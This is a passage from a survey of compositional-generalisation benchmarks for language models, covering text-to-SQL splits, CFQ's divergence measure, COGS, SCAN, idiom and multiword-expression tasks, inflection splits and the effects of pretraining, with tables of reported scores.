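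| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar (publications) | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Academic (publications) | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising, a system that cannot compose anything beat the network by ten points on the question split. On Academic, almost every question has its own query, so the two splits are nearly the same test, and the network's score dropped only seven points between them.

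The network's mistakes are more direct evidence of memorisation than the drop in accuracy. On the Advising query split, 675 of its 705 outputs were wrong but matched another query in the dataset except for the names. On ATIS, only 68 of 347 outputs were wrong in this way, and 111 were correct. The network mostly retrieved whole queries on Advising but recombined parts of queries on ATIS.

Repeated queries explain the gap between the splits but not why the query split is hard. On four datasets, Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also tried a query split with only one question per query, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. They recommend reporting both splits. If a dataset covers everything users will ask, the question split measures the skill that matters in practice, recognising a familiar request in new words.

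Training and test data can still share query structure after a query split. The 2018 method treats two queries that differ only in the table or column they use as different, so one can land in training and the other in the test set. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks table and column names, so both queries reduce to the same template.

### CFQ: measuring how far a split separates combinations

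Splits that hold out long outputs, one verb or some templates each change one visible property of the data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure that applies to any split and searched for the split that scores highest on it. Their dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The system has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts.

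A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. The rules are the *atoms*, and groups of rules applied together are the *combinations*. (Keysers and colleagues call these compounds, but they are unrelated to noun compounds.) In a good test, the atoms should occur in nearly the same proportions in the training and test data, and the combinations should differ as much as possible.

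Both comparisons use the Chernoff coefficient. Let pₖ be the share of item k among all items in the training set, and qₖ its share in the test set. Then

C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient:

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅

combination divergence = 1 − C₀.₁

The exponent α determines how much frequency matters. Suppose a combination makes up 1 percent of the training set and 50 percent of the test set. At α = 0.5 it adds √(0.01 × 0.5), or 0.07, to the sum. At α = 0.1 it adds 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or 0.34, much closer to the 0.5 it would add if it also made up 50 percent of the training set. With the lower exponent, a combination therefore counts as largely familiar if it occurs in training at all. For atoms, Keysers and colleagues wanted the frequencies to match.

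#### Four questions, worked by hand

Keysers and colleagues illustrate the idea with four questions:

- Who directed Inception?
- Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?
- Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?
- Who produced Inception?

The seven atoms are the two question forms ("Who" and "Did"), the two verbs and the three names. For simplicity, every pair of atoms in the same question counts here as one combination, with equal weight. The real method also uses larger groups and gives them different weights.

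If the first two questions are in the training set and the last two are in the test set, each set uses each atom once, so each atom's share is 1/7 in both. The coefficient is 7 × √(1/7 × 1/7) = 1, so the atom divergence is 0.

A "Who" question has three atoms, which form three pairs, and a "Did" question has four atoms, which form six. Each side therefore has nine pairs, each with a share of 1/9. Four pairs occur on both sides: Who + Inception, Did + Nolan, Did + Goldfinger and Nolan + Goldfinger. The other five on each side combine a verb with a word it doesn't occur with on the other side, such as Nolan + direct. The coefficient is 4 × (1/9)^0.1 × (1/9)^0.9 = 4/9, and the combination divergence is 5/9, or about 0.56.

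There are only three ways to divide four questions into two pairs:

| Training questions | Test questions | Atom divergence | Combination divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed…, Did Nolan produce… | Did Nolan direct…, Who produced… | 0 | 0.56 |
| Both with "direct" | Both with "produce" | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Both with "Who" | Both with "Did" | 0.71 | 1 |

The last row has the highest combination divergence, but only because "Did", "Nolan" and "Goldfinger" never occur in its training set, which makes it close to a lexical split. Keysers and colleagues allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02, which only the first row satisfies.

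#### The search and the results

Hundreds of thousands of questions can be divided in too many ways to check them all, so an algorithm builds the split one question at a time. It starts with two empty sets and repeatedly adds a question to one of them, choosing the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. Keysers and colleagues used it to make three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ, with combination divergences of 0.69 to 0.71. A random split had a combination divergence of 0.000. A split by query template had only 0.008, because the test templates contained much the same combinations as the training templates, in much the same proportions.

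They trained three networks from scratch, one LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and two versions of the Transformer (the design behind today's large language models). The table gives mean accuracy in percent, including results for SCAN split by the same method.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
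| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

A smaller training set cannot explain these drops, though it might explain those in the studies of hypernyms and noun compounds. Every split of CFQ had about 96,000 training questions, and on the random split all three networks scored above 95 percent with a tenth of the training data. Keysers and colleagues tuned the networks' settings on a random split, because a validation set resembling the test set would leak information about which combinations to expect.

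All three networks failed in every run on the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The question joins two verbs and two objects. The training set had 1,432 questions of this form with two verbs and 909 with two objects, but none with both. A typical wrong query had the director directing both films but editing only the first.

Across many splits with different target divergences, combination divergence accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy. Differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11 to 22 percent. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the link between divergence and accuracy also holds for networks designed for compositional tasks.

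Divergence only partly explains a split's difficulty. The networks scored between 29 and 37 percent on the first maximum-divergence split but averaged 15 to 19 percent over all three. The three divergences are almost equal, so something else must make the other two splits much harder. All three splits also have shorter examples in training than in testing, which may account for part of the drop in scores.

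### COGS: one hedgehog

Kim and Linzen (2020) built the *COGS* benchmark around specific gaps in the training data that an English speaker could fill. The system translates a sentence into a formula that records who did what. In the formula for "A cat smiled", x₁ is a cat and the agent of a smiling event x₂. The training set contains the word "hedgehog" once, as a subject, in a sentence like "A hedgehog ate the cake", while other nouns appear as both subjects and objects. The generalisation set uses "hedgehog" as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog."

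Kim and Linzen's generalisation set has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. They trained a Transformer and two kinds of LSTM from scratch on 24,155 examples. On a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set, the models scored between 96 and 99 percent. On the generalisation set, the Transformer averaged 35 percent, and the two LSTMs averaged 32 and 16 percent. These scores varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

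The averages combine very different results. The table gives the Transformer's accuracy on six of the cases.

| Case | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb to passive | "The crocodile blessed William." | "A muffin was blessed." | 99% |
| Object to subject | "Henry liked a cockroach." | "The cockroach ate the bat." | 87% |
| Subject to object | "A hedgehog ate the cake." | "The baby liked the hedgehog." | 31% |
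| Name alone to subject | "Paula" | "Paula sketched William." | 0% |
| Phrase on object to phrase on subject | "Noah ate the cake on the plate." | "The cake on the table burned." | 0% |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | Up to two levels | Three to twelve levels | 0% |

Kim and Linzen distinguish lexical generalisation, which puts a word into a structure the network has seen with other words, from structural generalisation, which requires a new structure. The Transformer averaged about 41 percent across the eighteen lexical cases and 0 across the three structural ones.

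A low score on the lexical cases may partly reflect how little the network can learn about a word from one example, not only a failure to combine words. Kim and Linzen test combinations that never occurred in training, but unlike Keysers and colleagues they don't try to match how often each word occurs in training and test. "Hedgehog", for example, has one training sentence and a thousand test sentences. When Kim and Linzen raised the number of training examples per word from one to 100, the Transformer's average across all cases rose from 35 to 63 percent. It scored 0 on the structural cases both times, so its average on the lexical cases rose from about 41 to about 74 percent.

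The lexical scores also depend on how researchers train the network. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) trained a small Transformer from scratch and got 98 percent on the test with names like "Paula". Kim and Linzen's Transformer had scored 0 on that test, so its score was not a limit of the architecture. One difference between the two studies is that Kim and Linzen stopped training once the loss on ordinary sentences stopped improving, while Jabbar and colleagues trained for a fixed 40 passes through the data. Jabbar and colleagues' Transformer still scored 0 on sentences where a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned".

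### Does the training data settle the answer?

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the two tasks differ in kind. To handle "Paula" as a subject, a network only has to group "Paula" with the other names, which already occur as subjects and objects. It can do this because COGS translates all names in the same format.

They tested this on ReCOGS, a revised version of COGS with cleaner formulas. When they gave Paula a formula shaped like a verb's, accuracy on sentences with Paula as subject fell from 92 to 3 percent. When they restored the formula but removed every name from subject position in training, accuracy was 22 percent. The network had been relying on clues from both the word itself and how similar words behave.

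In the other task, no prepositional phrase ever modifies a subject in training. Two rules then fit the training data equally well, one allowing such phrases on any noun and the other only on objects. Languages do have restrictions of the second kind. For example, English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat". Jabbar and colleagues conclude that the task is not well-posed, because the data do not single out the intended rule. To show what was missing, they added training sentences in which phrases beginning with "beside" modify subjects. Accuracy on subjects with other prepositions rose from 4 to 87 percent.

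Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* that this turns a structural task into a lexical one. They think the results show that the task is harder than the one with names, but not that it is unfair. They also reject the standard behind the argument, set out by Geiger and colleagues in 2019, that a training set is fair only if it shows each operation with every type of input the test requires. All three structural cases in COGS would fail this standard.

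Evidence from people does not settle the dispute. Kim and Smolensky (2024) taught adults an invented language in which adjectives modified only objects, then asked them to describe scenes that called for a modified subject. The participants produced the intended structure more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues answer that adults bring a lifetime of language experience to the task, while the networks start with none. Kim and Linzen had noted that their test may be harder than the task children face. In a sample of speech to children, they found 13 declarative sentences with a phrase modifying the subject and more than 100 with one modifying the object.

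Moisio and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between lexical and structural scores. They define the *type diversity* of a category as the number of ways the grammar can build something of that category. COGS has hundreds of nouns but very few ways to build a noun phrase, so its training data vary much more in words than in structures. They added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS, and generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN with different amounts of diversity. Accuracy rose with type diversity, and the correlation was equally strong for lexical and structural tests. Adding new kinds of noun phrase helped networks handle subjects that contain prepositional phrases. Moisio and colleagues also think their findings contradict the idea that combination divergence explains why such tasks are hard.

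On either account, a score of 0 on a structural case is weak evidence that networks cannot combine structures. The network may simply have learned a narrower rule that also fit the training data. The "beside" experiment supports this reading, because a little evidence against the narrower rule changed the result.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Specialised systems have largely solved the original tests. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many methods score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS, but need extra generated training data or major design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59 percent on SCAN for a model that was trained on randomly generated grammars and receives SCAN's command patterns as part of its input. Transformers trained directly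 on SCAN still failed on longer outputs and new templates.

Results for ordinary Transformers trained from scratch have changed less. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of about 38 percent on the first maximum-divergence split of CFQ and 37 to 43 percent on COGS. On COGS, training on a random third of the data gave 19 percent, while training on the third that was hardest for the network to learn gave 54 percent, more than training on the full set.

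Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested two pretrained language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained each with standard fine-tuning and with two forms of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final outputs. The table compares the range of their results with the best results from the original studies.

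| Test | Best original result | Fu and Liu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 20.8% | 12–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69–79% |
| COGS, generalisation set | 35% | 81–84% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 18.9% | 79–84% |

Scores on CFQ and COGS rose by about 50 points or more, but scores on the SCAN length split barely changed, and the "turn left" scores were lower than that of Lake and Baroni's small network. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of scores on the others, even though all of them are meant to measure the same ability.

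A COGS average of 81 to 84 percent is also possible without any structural generalisation, because a system that solves all 18 lexical cases and no structural case scores 18/21, or 85.7 percent. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a system that gets every lexical case right and still scores 0 when a prepositional phrase moves from object to subject. SLOG, a successor to COGS, makes such failures more visible. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), it adds 17 structural cases, including relative clauses and questions with words like "who" and "what".

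Fu and Liu's two models are small and date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Both models' pretraining data also probably included "hedgehog" as subject and as object, regardless of which uses the COGS training set left out.

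## Idioms, multiword expressions and other phrase tasks (2019–2022)

The noun-compound classifiers of 2016–2018 gave each word one fixed vector. Language models such as BERT compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in, so "trip" gets one vector in "guilt trip" and another in "train trip". When researchers tested these models on phrases, they applied the head split to new tasks. They also encountered phrases for which holding words out makes less sense, because the meaning of these phrases doesn't follow from their parts.

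### Six phrase tasks with one word held out

In *Still a Pain in the Neck*, Shwartz and Dagan (2019) built six tasks and tested the same simple classifiers on each. They compared word vectors that are the same in every context (word2vec, GloVe and fastText) with context-dependent vectors from ELMo, OpenAI's GPT and BERT, without updating any of them during training. For five of the tasks, they split the data so that one word of each phrase could not occur in both the training and test sets.

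| Task | Example of what the classifier decides | Word kept distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Verb-particle constructions | Is "take on" in this sentence a unit with its own meaning? | Verb |
| Light verb constructions | Does "make a decision" just mean "decide"? | Verb |
| Literality | Is "flea" literal in "flea market"? | Head |
| Compound relations | Does "part that makes up body" explain "body part"? | Head |
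| Adjective attributes | Does "hot" refer to temperature in "hot argument"? | Adjective |
| Phrase type | Which words in the sentence form a phrase, and of what type? | None |

The first two tasks use only six verbs: take, make, have, get, do and give. "Get" occurs in more positive than negative examples, so a rule based only on the verb would label "get through" a verb-particle construction in every sentence. Shwartz and Dagan split the data by verb to reduce this bias. For the compounds, they held out the head rather than the modifier because of a single-word baseline's results, which fits the earlier finding that heads reveal more about the label. They don't explain why they held out the adjective, but otherwise a rule that pairs "hot" with temperature would presumably do well.

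Splitting the data by one word of each phrase still allows the other word to appear in both training and test sets. This matters most for light verb constructions, where the noun carries most of the meaning. If "take a decision" is in the training set, a classifier can recognise "make a decision" in the test set by its noun, even though the two sets share no verbs.

The next table gives accuracy in percent, except for phrase type, which is scored by F1. The majority column shows the best score from three rules, which predict the most common training label overall, the most common for the phrase's first word, or the most common for its last word. For the human scores, Shwartz and Dagan took the majority vote of three online workers on 100 examples from each test set.

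| Task | Majority | Fixed vectors | Vectors in context | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-particle constructions | 23.6 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Light verb constructions | 43.7 | 74.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| Literality | 72.5 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Compound relations | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| Adjective attributes | 50.0 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 86.4 |
| Phrase type | 26.6 | 44.0 | 64.8 | – |

On the first three tasks, the models that read context scored within four points of people and well above the majority rules. On compound relations, the best model beat the rules by 4.3 points, which is six or seven answers on a test set of this size and could be luck. These models could usually detect that a word's meaning had shifted, but could hardly identify how the two nouns of a compound relate.

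The majority scores need careful reading, because a rule that memorizes each verb's usual label doesn't help with new verbs. The 23.6 on verb-particle constructions is even odder, since the task has only two possible answers. If the most common training label is right for at most 23.6 percent of the test sentences, always giving the other label is right for at least 76.4 percent. The fixed vectors' 60.5 is below that, and the 90.0 is about 14 points above it, compared with 66 points above the majority score. With only six verbs split among three sets, the proportion of positive examples can vary widely between sets, so a different split might have given quite different scores.

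A further experiment examined the source of the 65.1% accuracy on adjective attributes. The classifier normally receives a sentence containing the phrase, plus a paraphrase such as "loud refers to the volume of thunder". Given only the paraphrase, it still scored 59.4%, getting 63 of 106 test items right, compared with 69 when given both inputs. Judging which paraphrases sound plausible therefore accounts for most of its lead over chance.

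On the phrase type task, the only one with no words held out, the best model correctly labelled 85 percent of verb-particle constructions but only 8 percent of idiomatic verbs. Shwartz and Dagan concluded that it relied mostly on grammatical cues. They did not run any task on a random split, so their scores measure how well the models handled new verbs and heads but not how much familiar ones would have raised the results.

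### One example or none

*SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022), a competition on idioms, came closer to measuring that. Teams had to decide whether a phrase is idiomatic or literal in a given sentence. For example, "old hat" is literal in a sentence about drinking whiskey from one, and idiomatic in a sentence about things that are nothing new to a president. The data cover English, Portuguese and Galician, and extend *AStitchInLanguageModels* (2021), a collection of naturally occurring sentences with potentially idiomatic phrases.

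The test set has 50 phrases per language and 2,342 examples in all. The phrases range from the fully literal "insurance company" through "eager beaver" to the opaque "sugar daddy", as *Sign of the Times* (2024) describes them. Teams could enter two settings with the same test set:

- In the zero-shot setting, none of the test phrases occurs in the training data, which has 4,491 examples of 236 other phrases.
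- In the one-shot setting, teams also received one idiomatic and one literal example of each phrase in the development and test sets, where the data had both. This added 349 examples.

*OCHADAI at SemEval-2022 Task 2* (2022), a participant's description, confirms that one-shot systems could train on both sets of data. The design avoids the main weakness of the lexical splits on hypernyms and compounds because the test set stays the same and the training sets differ in size by only 8 percent. A difference in score can therefore hardly come from the amount of data. The table gives the highest F1 any team reached, averaged over the two labels.

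| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | .890 | .939 | .049 |
| English | .902 | .964 | .062 |
| Portuguese | .840 | .899 | .060 |
| Galician | .928 | .937 | .009 |
| Organisers' baseline, all languages | .654 | .865 | .211 |

The gap of about 5 points between the best scores understates how much the extra examples helped. Of the 16 teams that entered both settings, 14 scored higher in the one-shot setting, with a median gain of about 12 points. The best zero-shot team was an outlier, and its lead came from Galician, where it scored .928 and the next team .752. The baseline's 21-point gain probably overstates the effect, because the organisers gave their model the neighbouring sentences in one setting and the phrase itself as an extra input in the other. Galician had no training data apart from the one-shot examples, so the gain there also includes the effect of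 having any training data in that language.

One or two example sentences per phrase may help so much because they let a system memorise how the phrase is used. If each of the 250 phrases received one or two examples, the total of 349 means that 99 phrases got both an idiomatic and a literal example and 151 got only one. A phrase with a single example presumably has only one kind of use in the data, as "insurance company" would. A system that remembers that "insurance company" is literal then gets every test sentence with that phrase right without using the rest of the sentence. This lexical memorisation of whole phrases may work for more than half of them.

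Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues concluded that the zero-shot and one-shot settings call for different abilities. Someone who hears an idiom for the first time may recognise that it sounds like one, while someone who knows it connects the new use to earlier ones. They also wrote that methods that succeed in one setting fail in the other, which slightly overstates the results. The team that came second in the one-shot setting was 17th of 20 in the zero-shot setting, but the zero-shot winner came fifth in the one-shot.

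The zero-shot setting is a weaker control than a lexical split because it keeps test phrases out of the training data, but not the words in them. When "big fish" is in the test set, "big" and "fish" can still appear in training phrases, just as they can in a random split of noun compounds.

### A system that finds only what it knows

Teams in the idiom competition knew which phrase to judge. The PARSEME shared tasks, a series of competitions run by a multilingual research community, set the harder problem of finding multiword expressions in running text. The first three editions covered verbal expressions, such as "throw someone under the bus", whose behaviour or meaning is peculiar to the combination.

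In *Edition 1.2 of the PARSEME Shared Task*, Ramisch, Savary and colleagues (2020) focused their evaluation on expressions missing from the training data. They call an expression unseen if no expression with the same set of dictionary forms is annotated in the training or validation data. "Threw him under the bus" therefore counts as seen if "throws her under the bus" was annotated in the training data. The previous edition checked only the training data, which introduced a bias because developers had already met some of the "unseen" expressions while tuning their systems.

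An ordinary split would have left some languages with too few unseen expressions to measure performance on them, as in the previous edition, where Romanian had only 26. Ramisch and colleagues therefore searched for a test size that would give each language about 300 unseen expressions. They then drew 100 random splits of that size and kept the one closest to both the target number and the average share of unseen expressions. Unseen expressions still ranged from 7 percent of the test expressions in Romanian to 69 percent in Irish.

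The table shows F1 averaged over the 14 languages for the five systems with the best overall scores.

| System | Method | All expressions | Unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTLB-STRUCT | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 70.1 | 38.5 |
| Seen2Seen | Rules that extract and filter candidates | 66.2 | 1.1 |
| Seen2Unseen | The same, with word substitution and translation | 63.0 | 13.7 |
| TRAVIS-multi (13 languages) | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 59.1 | 30.5 |
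| ERMI | Recurrent network | 58.2 | 26.2 |

Seen2Seen came second overall even though its recall on unseen expressions was only 0.6 percent. It serves much the same purpose here as the single-word baseline does for noun compounds. Seen2Unseen found more expressions, but its overall precision was 63 percent, compared with 76 percent for Seen2Seen, and its F1 was three points lower.

The figures for all expressions include the unseen ones, so the gap in recall between seen and unseen expressions is larger than the table suggests. The mixture formula gives an estimate of recall on seen expressions alone. On average, 33 percent of the test expressions were unseen. MTLB-STRUCT found 69.1 percent of all expressions and 41.1 percent of the unseen ones, which implies that it found roughly 83 percent of the seen ones. The same calculation gives about 87 percent for Seen2Seen. Both estimates are rough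 because they treat an average over 14 languages as if it were one collection. On seen expressions, Seen2Seen's rules and filters seem to have found about as much as MTLB-STRUCT's fine-tuned language model, which did better on unseen ones.

Across languages, the best F1 was strongly and negatively correlated with the share of test expressions that were unseen in training (−0.90), but only weakly correlated with the number of annotated expressions in the training data (0.23).

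The gap already existed in the 2018 edition, where the winning system, which Taslimipoor and Rohanian (2018) describe in *SHOMA at Parseme Shared Task on Automatic Identification of VMWEs*, scored 58.1 on all expressions and 28.5 on unseen ones. The 10-point rise on unseen expressions by 2020 doesn't cleanly measure progress because the languages and data had also changed.

*Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task* (Scholivet, Savary and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which covers 17 languages and adds other kinds of expression, such as "hot dog" and "by and large". MTLB-STRUCT won again, with an F1 of 57.3, while a baseline that prompts a large language model scored 23.3. Scholivet and colleagues report that the known difficulties remain unsolved, especially for unseen expressions, though they say a tight schedule may have kept teams from building more complex systems. They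 also annotated new test texts, because language models might have trained on the published ones. This meant they could no longer choose a split to get a set number of unseen expressions.

### Must idioms be memorised?

A head split for noun compounds assumes that a competent reader could label the new compound. That assumption is less safe for idioms. For example, "brass ring" can mean a prize, which a reader can't work out from the meanings of "brass" and "ring".

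Ramisch and colleagues conclude that a system trained on annotated examples can generalise to variants of the multiword expressions it knows, but not much further. Each expression has its own peculiarities, so a handful of known ones give little help with the next. A few expressions are frequent and most are rare, so new text keeps bringing up ones that the annotated data lack. A system can usually identify the expressions it knows by spotting their words, because a study of five languages found that the vast majority of expressions never occur with a literal meaning, though most could in principle.

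On this view, Seen2Seen's score of 66.2 is not inflated, because knowing the expressions is the skill being tested, much as in a vocabulary test. Unseen expressions show whether the dictionary is complete. Ramisch and colleagues therefore supplied unannotated text in which systems could look for new expressions, from 12.7 million to 2.5 billion words per language. Only one of the nine systems seems to have used this text.

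Scores on unseen expressions are still informative, because some expressions follow rules. In Chinese, two simple rules about verbs would reach an F1 of 27.3 on unseen expressions, and the best system reached 60.2. Context also helps. Shwartz and Dagan cite a 1999 study of second-language learners of English, who did best with unfamiliar idioms when they guessed from the context (57 percent success) and next best when they relied on the literal meanings (22 percent). Told that Robert was "robbing the cradle" by dating a sixteen-year-old, learners could reason from the girl's age and from the fact that babies sleep in cradles. The third-placed system in the zero-shot idiom setting used context more crudely, by comparing the meaning of the phrase with that of its surroundings, and scored .774.

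Such clues can also be shallow. Shwartz and Dagan mention a model that seemed to distinguish idioms from other phrases, but its developers found that it was separating abstract contexts from concrete ones. That cue transfers to new idioms, so testing on held-out idioms doesn't reveal the problem, just as a lexical split did not reveal that hypernym classifiers had learned to recognise category words.

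A low score on unseen idioms is thus weaker evidence of a flaw than a low score on unseen heads, since it partly reflects facts that a system couldn't work out by reasoning. But predicting how a system will do on new text still requires the score on unseen idioms. Suppose a system finds 83 percent of seen expressions and 41 percent of unseen ones in every language. It would find 80 percent of all expressions in Romanian but only 54 percent in Irish, where a larger share is unseen.

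### Shared base words in inflection

Testing systems on new words is fairer for inflection, because much of inflection follows rules. A system receives a base word, or lemma, and a set of grammatical features, and must produce the matching form, such as "walked" from "walk" plus past tense. Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty found in 2022 that base words shared between training and test data had inflated scores on the task.

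*Morphological Inflection* (2023) sorts test items into four kinds according to what appeared in the training data. For example, a training set might contain only "walk" with the present participle ("walking") and "jump" with the past tense ("jumped").

| Test item | Base word | Features |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" + past ("walked") | Seen | Seen |
| "walk" + third person singular ("walks") | Seen | New |
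| "bake" + past ("baked") | New | Seen |
| "bake" + third person singular ("bakes") | New | New |

The combination of word and features is new in all four cases, so a test set without duplicates can still consist entirely of base words seen in training. Splitting by base word puts all the forms of a word on the same side of the split, which leaves only the cases in the last two rows.

A familiar base word helps more with irregular forms than with those of regular verbs like "walk". If the training set has "bought" as the past tense of "buy", a system can copy it to get the past participle right. If the training set has no form of "seek", the system must have learned "sought" elsewhere or guess it. Splitting the data by base word can therefore lower scores for the same reason unseen idioms do, because systems have to learn some irregular forms one by one.

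Most words occur in only a few of their possible forms, so, as *Morphological Inflection* points out, both children and deployed systems have to produce new forms of known words as well as forms of new words. Because both abilities are needed in practice, they should be scored separately.

Whether a base word occurs in plain training text may affect scores much less than whether its labelled forms occur in the training data. In *The SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task on Unsupervised Morphological Paradigm Completion* (2020), systems had to produce all the forms of a word after learning only from raw text and a list of base words. The two baselines scored almost the same on base words that occurred in the text as on those that didn't, at most 0.12 percentage points apart on average, although the organisers had expected higher scores for the words that occurred.

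### Words shared inside a pair of phrases

All these controls address words shared between training and test data. Words shared by the two texts in a single test item can also raise scores on phrase tasks.

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, aimed to remove this cue. They took phrase vectors from BERT and four related models and ran two tests. The first used 3,345 phrase pairs to measure how well the cosine between two phrases' vectors agrees with human similarity ratings. In the second, which used 13,050 pairs, a small neural network received both vectors and decided whether the phrases were paraphrases.

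They then made a controlled version of each test:

- For the ratings, they kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases consist of the same two words in opposite order. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" .812 for similarity, but "law school" and "school law" only .382.
- For the paraphrases, they used 11,770 pairs that share exactly half their words. "Communication infrastructure" has "telecommunications infrastructure" as a paraphrase and "data infrastructure" as a non-paraphrase.

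Accuracy on the paraphrase test fell from very high to slightly above chance (50 percent), and many of the correlations with human ratings fell to roughly zero. Putting the phrases into full sentences helped a little, but the best accuracy was still about 60 percent and the best correlation under 0.3. Yu and Ettinger concluded that the models' phrase vectors record which words a phrase contains but little about how those words combine.

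The tests themselves account for part of the drop. One of the phrase vectors Yu and Ettinger tried was the average of the word vectors, which ignores word order. With fixed word vectors, "law school" and "school law" would therefore have identical phrase vectors, and no correlation would be possible. The paraphrase labels came from a database whose quality scores were assigned by a statistical model. Yu and Ettinger report no human accuracy on the controlled pairs, and some people might well accept "data infrastructure" as a paraphrase.

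In a follow-up paper, *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) tested whether further training would help. They trained the same five models either on PAWS-QQP, where a model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, or on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it rates how positive or negative phrases of different lengths are. Afterwards the models still scored over 90 percent on uncontrolled paraphrase pairs and just above chance on controlled ones. The clearest gain was in BERT, whose best correlation on the reversed pairs rose from about 0.2 to 0.39 after sentiment training.

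Word overlap doesn't reveal which pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases, but Yu and Ettinger found another cue that helps. Many of the pairs were made by swapping words, and those in which a word had moved only a short distance tended to be paraphrases. A classifier given only that distance got 71.3 percent right, compared with 80.1 percent for BERT and 91.2 percent for the best model.

Controlling word overlap within pairs stops a classifier from succeeding by counting shared words, but the classifier can still do well by remembering that a certain phrase usually appeared in non-paraphrases. Splitting the vocabulary between training and test data (a lexical split) prevents this, though a system can still count shared words. Yu and Ettinger partly guarded against memorisation by giving each source phrase as many paraphrases as non-paraphrases. They held out a quarter of the pairs for testing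 but describe no lexical split. Their models scored so close to chance on the controlled pairs that memorisation cannot have added much. If the scores had been 85 percent, only a lexical split could have ruled out memorisation.

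## When pretraining has already seen the held-out words (2021–2024)

Pretrained language models do far better on SCAN and COGS than the networks first tested on them. But the benchmarks' training sets deliberately leave certain words out of certain contexts, and pretraining can supply the missing examples. The COGS training set never uses "hedgehog" as an object, for example, yet a model pretrained on a large part of the web has almost certainly seen the word used that way.

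### What pretraining added

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) tested T5, a pretrained text-to-text model. T5 was nearly perfect on SCAN's "jump" split, where Lake and Baroni's best network had scored 1.2 percent. They suggested that pretraining places similar words close together in the model's internal representations, so what it learns about "walk twice" carries over to "jump twice". Lake and Baroni's network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. But pretraining lowered accuracy on SCAN's length split by an average of 8.5 percent, and the best score on CFQ's maximum-divergence splits was 42.1 percent, even with a simplified query format.

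In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) compared models pretrained on very different material. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column averages seven SCAN splits. Marian is a smaller translation model.

| Model and pretraining data | COGS | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, none | 32.3 | 0.0 | 43.3 |
| T5, mainly English web text | 83.3 | 93.6 | 65.2 |
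| T5 design, 101 languages, under 5% English | 83.4 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| T5 design, mainly program code | 82.6 | 5.2 | 66.4 |
| T5 design, protein sequences | 16.1 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| Marian, none | 62.7 | 2.9 | 59.4 |
| Marian, German-to-French translation | 83.4 | 62.7 | 70.6 |

A model pretrained only to translate German into French matched T5 on COGS, although COGS is in English. Orhan took this as evidence against the idea that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words are similar. The result also counts against the simple explanation that pretrained models do well because they have already seen the test words, since this model is unlikely to have read much English text containing words like "hedgehog".

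The COGS column doesn't settle the question, though, because four of the five pretrained models scored almost the same, probably close to the 85.7 percent that a system can reach without solving any structural case. Scores differ widely on the SCAN "jump" split, where T5 scored 93.6 percent and the two models pretrained mainly on other languages or on code scored under 10. But the German-to-French model's 62.7 percent doesn't fit a ranking by how much English the models saw in pretraining.

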